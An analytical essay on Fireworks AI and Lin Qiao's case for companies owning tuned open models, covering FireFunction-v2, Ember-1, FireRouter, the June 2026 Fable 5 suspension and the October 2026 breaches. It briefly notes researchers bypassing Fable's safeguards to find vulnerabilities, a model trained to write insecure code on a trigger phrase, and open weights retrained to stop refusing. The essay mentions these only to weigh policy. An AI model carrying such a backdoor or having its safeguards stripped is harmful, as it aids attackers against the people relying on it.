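FireFunction-v2, from June 2024, is the clearest example of a smaller specialist competing with a leading general model. It is a version of Llama 3 70B tuned for function calling. Fireworks AI's *Firefunction-v2* reports that it averages 0.81 across six tests, against 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and costs 90 cents per million output tokens instead of $15. On the five function-calling tests, tuning raised the average from Llama 3's 0.71 to 0.81, ahead of GPT-4o's 0.77. On the sixth test, which measures conversation, tuning lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.84, the trade-off that Qiao says comes with specialisation.

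Fireworks had limited this loss by mixing ordinary conversation into the training data. It warned that other open function-calling models were so narrow that they did well on benchmarks but badly in real use. Users wanted a model that mostly chatted and occasionally called a function, so even this specialised model had to be fairly general.

The lead might not have lasted. Function calling is now a normal feature of general models, and in May 2026 Fireworks AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had no version after v2. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that innovations in compound systems can be early signs of what frontier models will do later. That is roughly what the bitter lesson predicts.

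The reasoning system f1 took the same approach. AlternativeTo's *Fireworks AI launches f1, a new compound AI model* (2024) describes it as several open models combined at inference, which developers direct with an ordinary prompt. It applied Qiao's declarative idea, and Fireworks said it matched or beat many closed frontier models at reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had insisted that nobody could reproduce o1 by chaining calls to open models, but Qiao thought there was more than one way to reach that goal. Two months after f1's launch, DeepSeek released R1, a single open model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which nearly matched o1. Open models after that mostly followed R1's approach rather than f1's.

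Fireworks also built its Ember-1, released in September 2026, by retraining one large reasoning model, Kimi K3. According to Fireworks AI's *Introducing Ember-1* (2026), Ember-1 gives the same quality with 40% fewer tokens. Reasoning can take up more than 90% of the tokens Kimi K3 produces, and in a long task the model rereads its earlier reasoning at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the model rereads 45,000 tokens over 10 turns and 190,000 over 20. Cutting the reasoning by 40% lowers the 20-turn total to 114,000.

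Customers had asked for a cheaper Kimi K3, but turning down its reasoning setting lowered quality too much. Fireworks ran more than 50 training experiments to shorten the reasoning while keeping useful self-correction. It reports reductions of 35% to 50% across seven benchmarks and two customers' live traffic, with no loss of accuracy. On Bedside Bench, a set of 500 clinical cases, it says no open or closed model it tested offered a better combination of score and cost, which does not necessarily mean its model had the highest score.

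Ember-1 is good evidence for retraining but weak evidence for small specialists. Kimi K3 is huge, and Fireworks trained Ember-1 on mathematics, coding, conversation, search and more so that the savings would apply widely, which makes it a cheaper general model. Cognition's SWE-2, which the Korean forum post *Ember-1* (2026) describes as Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning for coding, is closer to what Qiao has in mind.

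The strongest version of her claim is that a small tuned model can beat the best closed models on a company's own task. Jon Krohn, the SuperDataScience host, told her in March 2026 that Fireworks' customers could do this in under a month. Qiao said she was "very bullish" on the approach but gave no example with numbers. The claim is plausible for narrow tasks, as FireFunction-v2 showed in 2024, but Fireworks' main results from 2026 are about large models and lower costs.

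### A router with a closed model inside

Fireworks has used routers to test the idea that different models suit different tasks. In July 2026, Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 is competitive with Fable; Kimi K3 + Fable is SoTA* compared Kimi K3 with Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 on more than 1,000 tasks. Kimi K3 was stronger at command-line work and symbolic mathematics, and Fable at web work and data visualisation. Fireworks says that routing between them can reach 93% accuracy, better than either model alone.

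How impressive this is depends on whether the router chooses before or after the models answer. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 tasks, with 70 in common. At least one model solves each of 90 tasks, so a perfect router would solve 90. A router that chose at random would solve about 80. A real product has to choose before the answers are available, so it will solve fewer than 90.

FireRouter with Opus, released in September, has had a more realistic test. For each user turn in a coding session, it estimates how well Claude Opus 5.5 and two open models, GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash, would do and what each would cost. The estimate includes the cost of switching models, since a new model has to process the earlier conversation again while the current one can reuse stored work. FireRouter then picks the model with the best balance of quality and cost.

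For more than a month, Fireworks AI randomly assigned its own coding sessions to the router or to Opus alone (*Introducing FireRouter with Opus*, 2026). Sessions cost an average of $6.63 with the router and $15.36 with Opus alone, a saving of 57%. The router succeeded on 78.7% of graded turns and Opus on 80.2%.

If Opus solves 80 of 100 tasks for $100, the router solves about 78 for $43, or about 55 cents per solved task instead of $1.25. Opus solves one or two more tasks for an extra $57, which is a lot for routine work but cheap if each failure takes an engineer an hour to fix.

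The saving is uncertain by 19 percentage points either way, so the router's bill in this example could be between $24 and $62. Fireworks gives no margin of error for accuracy, and a company with harder coding work would probably have to use Opus more often. Still, random assignment makes this the best evidence that Fireworks has published for using several models. It supports sending easy work to cheaper general models rather than specialised ones, since neither GLM model is a specialist in the customer's business. The router also sends harder work to Opus, a closed model, so customers still depend on Anthropic.

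Of these four Fireworks products, only FireFunction-v2 has public weights. LLM Reference's *f1 Models by Fireworks AI* lists f1 as proprietary, and the Korean forum post lists Ember-1 as unreleased. Fireworks offers FireRouter as a service, and its announcement doesn't mention a download.

| Product | Released | What it is | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireFunction-v2 | June 2024 | Llama 3 70B tuned for function calling | Yes |
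| f1 | November 2024 | Several open models combined for reasoning | No |
| Ember-1 | September 2026 | Kimi K3 retrained to reason more briefly | No |
| FireRouter with Opus | September 2026 | Router for one closed and two open models | None announced |

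## The claim that companies should own their AI

Customers who use FireRouter with Opus depend on Anthropic. Qiao's third claim is that businesses should escape this kind of dependence by owning their AI instead of renting it. She made the argument in her January 2026 op-ed, where she wrote that companies were getting poor returns because they had bought general-purpose chatbots and expected them to work with too little customisation.

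### The case against renting

Qiao describes a customer service team that builds an assistant on a closed model. The team writes its prompts to suit that model's quirks and designs its workflows around features that only one supplier offers. The team's data builds up in systems the team doesn't control. When the supplier updates the model, the old prompts produce inconsistent answers, the team's tests break, and the team can't find out what changed.

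Users of Claude Fable 5 had a similar experience in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block one way of getting hacking help from the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The service sends blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. A company with a coding product built on Fable had no say in the change, but it could have kept a downloaded model unchanged.

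Switching between open models takes work too. Prompts that suit Kimi K3 may not suit GLM 5.3, so the team would have to rewrite and retest them. But with a downloaded model, the company chooses when to do this. It can also prepare for a switch without giving up closed models. In a 2025 interview with Ksenia Se of Turing Post, Qiao said Fireworks shows enterprises how to build a gateway, software that connects to whichever suppliers they want, and gives them private tests for comparing models. If a closed model does better, Fireworks shows them the results and lets them decide.

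She also objects that a company's queries reveal how its customers think and how it has refined its work over the years, information that closed developers can't get from the web. She writes that even if a vendor keeps its promise not to train on this data, the company is still sending its insights "into a black box".

That last step is weaker. If a vendor never trains on a company's queries, rivals can't benefit from them through the vendor's models. The company can also keep its own copy of every query. The remaining risk is that the vendor changes its policy or loses the data. Anthropic changed its policy for Fable and now keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this "carries real costs for us with customers".

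### What rivals can't copy

Qiao made a more positive argument to Cameron Adams, a co-founder of the design software company Canva. Their conversation appeared in Chinese in November 2026, but they probably spoke before Fireworks's July funding round, because Adams introduced Fireworks as a $4 billion company. According to the editors' paraphrase in NetEase's *当AI应用越来越好抄，估值175亿美元的Fireworks靠什么建立护城河？* (2026), she said that a competitor with coding agents can quickly build an app with similar functions, but would struggle to copy the preferences, intentions and interactions that users have left over time.

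This is a good reason to keep the data, but a company doesn't always need its own model to use it. If a designer always picks muted colours and large type, the app can store that preference as a sentence and add it to every request, whichever model it uses. Training makes more sense when the pattern is too complicated to write down, such as which of 50 layouts a certain kind of customer will keep. Sequoia's *Own Your Intelligence* reports similar advice from Qiao, that a company should supply missing facts with the request and train the model on preferences when the problem is taste.

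The argument also favours companies that already have many users. A start-up with 200 customers has little interaction data to train on, so it is more likely to be the one copying.

### The figures she relies on

The op-ed cites an IBM survey in which 51% of companies using open-source AI tools reported positive returns, compared with about 40% of those that did not use them. Qiao presents this as a gap between companies "succeeding with open models" and those "stagnating with closed providers".

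The survey company Morning Consult questioned 2,413 people who make technology decisions at companies with more than 100 employees, in 12 countries. The survey ran in October and November 2024 (Morning Consult, *ROI of AI*, 2024), so the results were more than a year old when Qiao used them. IBM, which sells open-source AI software, commissioned the survey (IBM, 2024).

The numbers are at least consistent with each other. Tech Monitor reports that 60% of respondents already used open-source platforms. If 51% of that group and 41% of the rest saw positive returns, the overall figure should be 0.6 × 51 + 0.4 × 41 = 47%, as IBM reported. In a random sample of this size, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

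Skill is a more likely explanation for the link between open-source AI tools and better finances. A company with good AI engineers is more likely both to use open-source tools and to make money from AI. IT-Online quotes IBM as saying that open-source tools "may correlate" with better finances. "Open-source AI tools" is also a wider category than open-weight models, and a company that uses them may use closed models as well.

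The op-ed's claim that 95% of companies saw no return on $30 billion to $40 billion of AI investment comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). The report's summary uses the phrase "zero return", but another passage, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), refers to "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no measurable effect on profit and loss. A tool that saves each employee ten minutes a day could be worth having even if it had no such effect.

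The researchers looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, according to PPC Land. These methods can help explain why projects fail, but they can't give a precise failure rate for all companies. The result also conflicts with the IBM survey, and Qiao cites both without mentioning the conflict. If 41% of companies without open-source tools had positive returns, it can't be true that 95% of all companies had no return, so the two studies must be measuring different things.

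The MIT researchers' explanation supports Qiao's argument more than the 95% figure does. They blamed a "learning gap", meaning that most of the systems didn't retain feedback or adapt to their context. This is close to her own diagnosis, although a company could also address the gap by giving a closed model a record of past corrections.

Her third figure is that more than 90% of the world's data is private. In Chow's transcript, she gives Jon Krohn this figure without a source. It is plausible by volume, but volume is a poor measure of usefulness. A shop's security cameras can record more data in a day than its customer service team writes in a year, and most of the footage would be useless for training a sales assistant. Each company can also use only its own share of the 90%. A company would do better to test whether its records improve a model's results on its own tasks.

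### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut them off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

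The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic answered that many weaker models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones.

Qiao responded within days with an essay called "Owning vs. Renting Intelligence". In its opening lines, visible in *Own the intelligence. Don't offload it* (elvis, 2026), she called the merits of the government's decision "almost beside the point". It mattered more to her that a company had built on intelligence it didn't control and was suddenly exposed.

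Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, almost 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the risk applies to more than one developer.

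The episode supports Qiao's argument about control, since no order to Anthropic could have stopped a company from running weights it had already downloaded. The practical damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for many companies to depend on it, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. A similar order against a model in use for a year would do far more harm.

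Using an open model through Fireworks gives only part of this protection. Fireworks is an American company, so the government could order it to stop serving a model too. Its customers could then move the weights to their own machines or to a host in another country, if the law allowed it.

### What a customer can take away

Customers of Fireworks still rent its processors and the software that runs their models. Qiao defends this kind of renting. In her conversation with Krohn, she recalled that companies once thought it crazy to move their most important applications from locked data centres to someone else's cloud, but that the flexibility proved more efficient in the long run. In her op-ed, she also warns that companies that were slow to move to the cloud fell behind. Her claim that companies should own their AI therefore applies only to the model, not to the machines that run it.

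A company that wants to leave its supplier is in roughly this position:

| What the company uses | If it leaves a closed developer | If it leaves Fireworks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data and tests | Can take its copies | Can take its copies |
| The base model | Loses access | Can run the same public weights elsewhere |
| The results of fine-tuning | Leaves them behind | Can take them if its contract lets it export the tuned weights |
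| Serving software and processors | Must replace them | Must replace them |
| Fireworks' own Ember-1 or FireRouter | Not applicable | Loses access |

Tuned weights matter most here, because they contain what the company paid to teach the model. If they come as an adapter, the new host must also run the same base model. Fireworks hasn't released the weights for Ember-1, so a customer that builds on it is renting, much like a customer of Anthropic.

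The tuned weights also lose value quickly. Qiao told Krohn that models depreciate very fast and that a new one tops the leaderboards every couple of weeks. A company's data and tests stay useful when it moves to a newer model, and it can own both whichever supplier it uses.

### The October 2026 breaches

Fireworks' security failures in October made the question of who holds a company's data more concrete. In its first notice, which DoNews dates to 9 October, Fireworks confirmed only the loss of access keys. In an update on 9 November, it said the intruder had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Billing and account information also leaked.

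The update also disclosed a second intrusion, on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that this intrusion exposed more customer datasets. Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group and said it had notified the affected customers.

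Notion, a Fireworks AI customer that makes workplace software, found that the exposed files included transcripts of its users' AI chats. According to Arghire's *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most had no label showing who wrote them. Uber, another customer, told US state authorities that hackers had taken drivers' personal information, reportedly including licence details. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that at least 7,870 people in three states were affected.

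Fireworks has found no evidence that ordinary prompts or answers leaked, and its inference service doesn't store them by default. Notion's transcripts were in a dataset for a feature that sorts and analyses AI use. This complicates Qiao's argument, because a customer that only runs a model can leave very little data with its supplier, but one that follows her advice and trains on its users' behaviour may have to upload the data she says rivals can't copy. Closed developers can suffer breaches too, so the episode isn't evidence that Fireworks is less secure than they are, but it shows that owning a model doesn't protect data held by a supplier.

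Notion's response also shows how easily a customer can leave. Fireworks warned Notion on the evening of 2 November. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that Notion had disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after. Notion also stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks and switched off the affected feature. Fireworks meanwhile suspended some self-service dataset uploads and downloads, which could have made leaving harder for a customer without its own copies.

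### Two paths, or both

In Fireworks' July 2026 funding announcement, Qiao described the choice more broadly: "There are two paths forward for AI" (Fireworks, 2026). On one, a few big laboratories own intelligence and everyone else rents it. On the other, which Fireworks is working towards, every company builds its own specialised intelligence.

The same announcement describes customers that "complement frontier closed models" with customised open ones. Gavin Baker of Atreides, which co-led the funding round, expected companies to use the two kinds together more and more. Companies that customise open models also depend on a few big laboratories, the ones that train those models.

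Sequoia, another Fireworks investor, is more cautious than Qiao. It writes that the closed developers' services "are still the right answer" for many workloads, and that it is not advising companies to leave them. A closed model gives a product "a high floor, but also a lower ceiling". A company that owns its system can achieve better results, but it has to build more of the system itself and may end up with something worse. Sequoia's concession is more credible because it would gain from Fireworks having more customers.

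Its example of Harvey, a legal AI company, shows how much work is involved. Harvey has done a surprising amount of research with a team of seven. But to measure how well models do legal work, it built a benchmark of more than 1,200 tasks across 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 grading criteria written by experts, or about 60 per task. A company that sells legal AI can justify this expense, but one that only wants a chatbot to answer questions about its holiday policy probably can't.

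Evidence of how many companies have chosen open models is thin and comes mostly from sellers. In IBM's survey, nearly half of companies planned to use open-source AI to get more from their investments in 2025, but some may not have done so. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and a fast-growing volume of tokens, but the whole market was growing too. Enterprise budgets for language models rose 75% in 2025, according to Contrary Research, so growth at one host doesn't show whether open models are taking business from closed ones.

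### Worries about Chinese models

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and companies may not want to trust them with sensitive data. 20VC listed this concern among the questions for its July 2026 interview with Qiao. She had addressed part of it in March, when she told Krohn that enterprises were beginning to understand that a model doesn't send data to another country by itself. A provider that hosts the model in the United States can protect its inputs and outputs. She acknowledged that legal teams also ask what a model's licence allows and whether its output stays within suitable guardrails.

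She is right about where the data goes, since the host controls the machines that run the model. But hosting can't change what the model learned in training. A developer could train a model to give slanted answers on political subjects, or to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears, and the model would behave the same way on a server in California. Fine-tuning may reduce the political slant, but the insecure code is harder to rule out because a tester may never try the right phrase.

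The supply of new models is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Companies would keep the weights they already had, but such limits could stop them from getting new ones. Because models become outdated quickly, this would soon affect Qiao's customers.

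### Weights that nobody can recall

Qiao's argument is about what benefits the company that owns a model, while the main safety objection to open weights is about the risks to everyone else. A developer can't withdraw published weights from people who have copied them. Those people can run the model without the developer's classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

A closed developer can still control its model after release. In the Fable episode, Anthropic shut the model off, trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and brought the model back. The company can also search 30 days of stored data for signs of misuse. None of this would work on a model already running on someone else's machines, which protects businesses from losing their models but also means that no one can take a dangerous model away from a criminal.

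The worry grows as open models improve. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing has any way to catch a Chinese model with Mythos-level abilities before its developer publishes the weights. If Barry is right that open models are six to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, the weights of such a model could be published within months of a closed model reaching the same level.

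Advocates of open models reply that defenders benefit from access more than attackers do. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes this argument against the June shutdown, saying that defenders are more numerous and better coordinated, so taking away a strong model mostly hurts them. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless and said comparable abilities already existed elsewhere. Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 supports them in this case, since an attacker could have used the open model to find the same flaws.

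But they were defending access to closed models, which the developer can still monitor and correct. The case for publishing weights can't rely on those protections. It is fairly strong when a new model adds little to what attackers can already download. It is much weaker for the first open model that can do something new and dangerous, because defenders would need time to repair their systems, and the developer couldn't give them that time by withdrawing the model.
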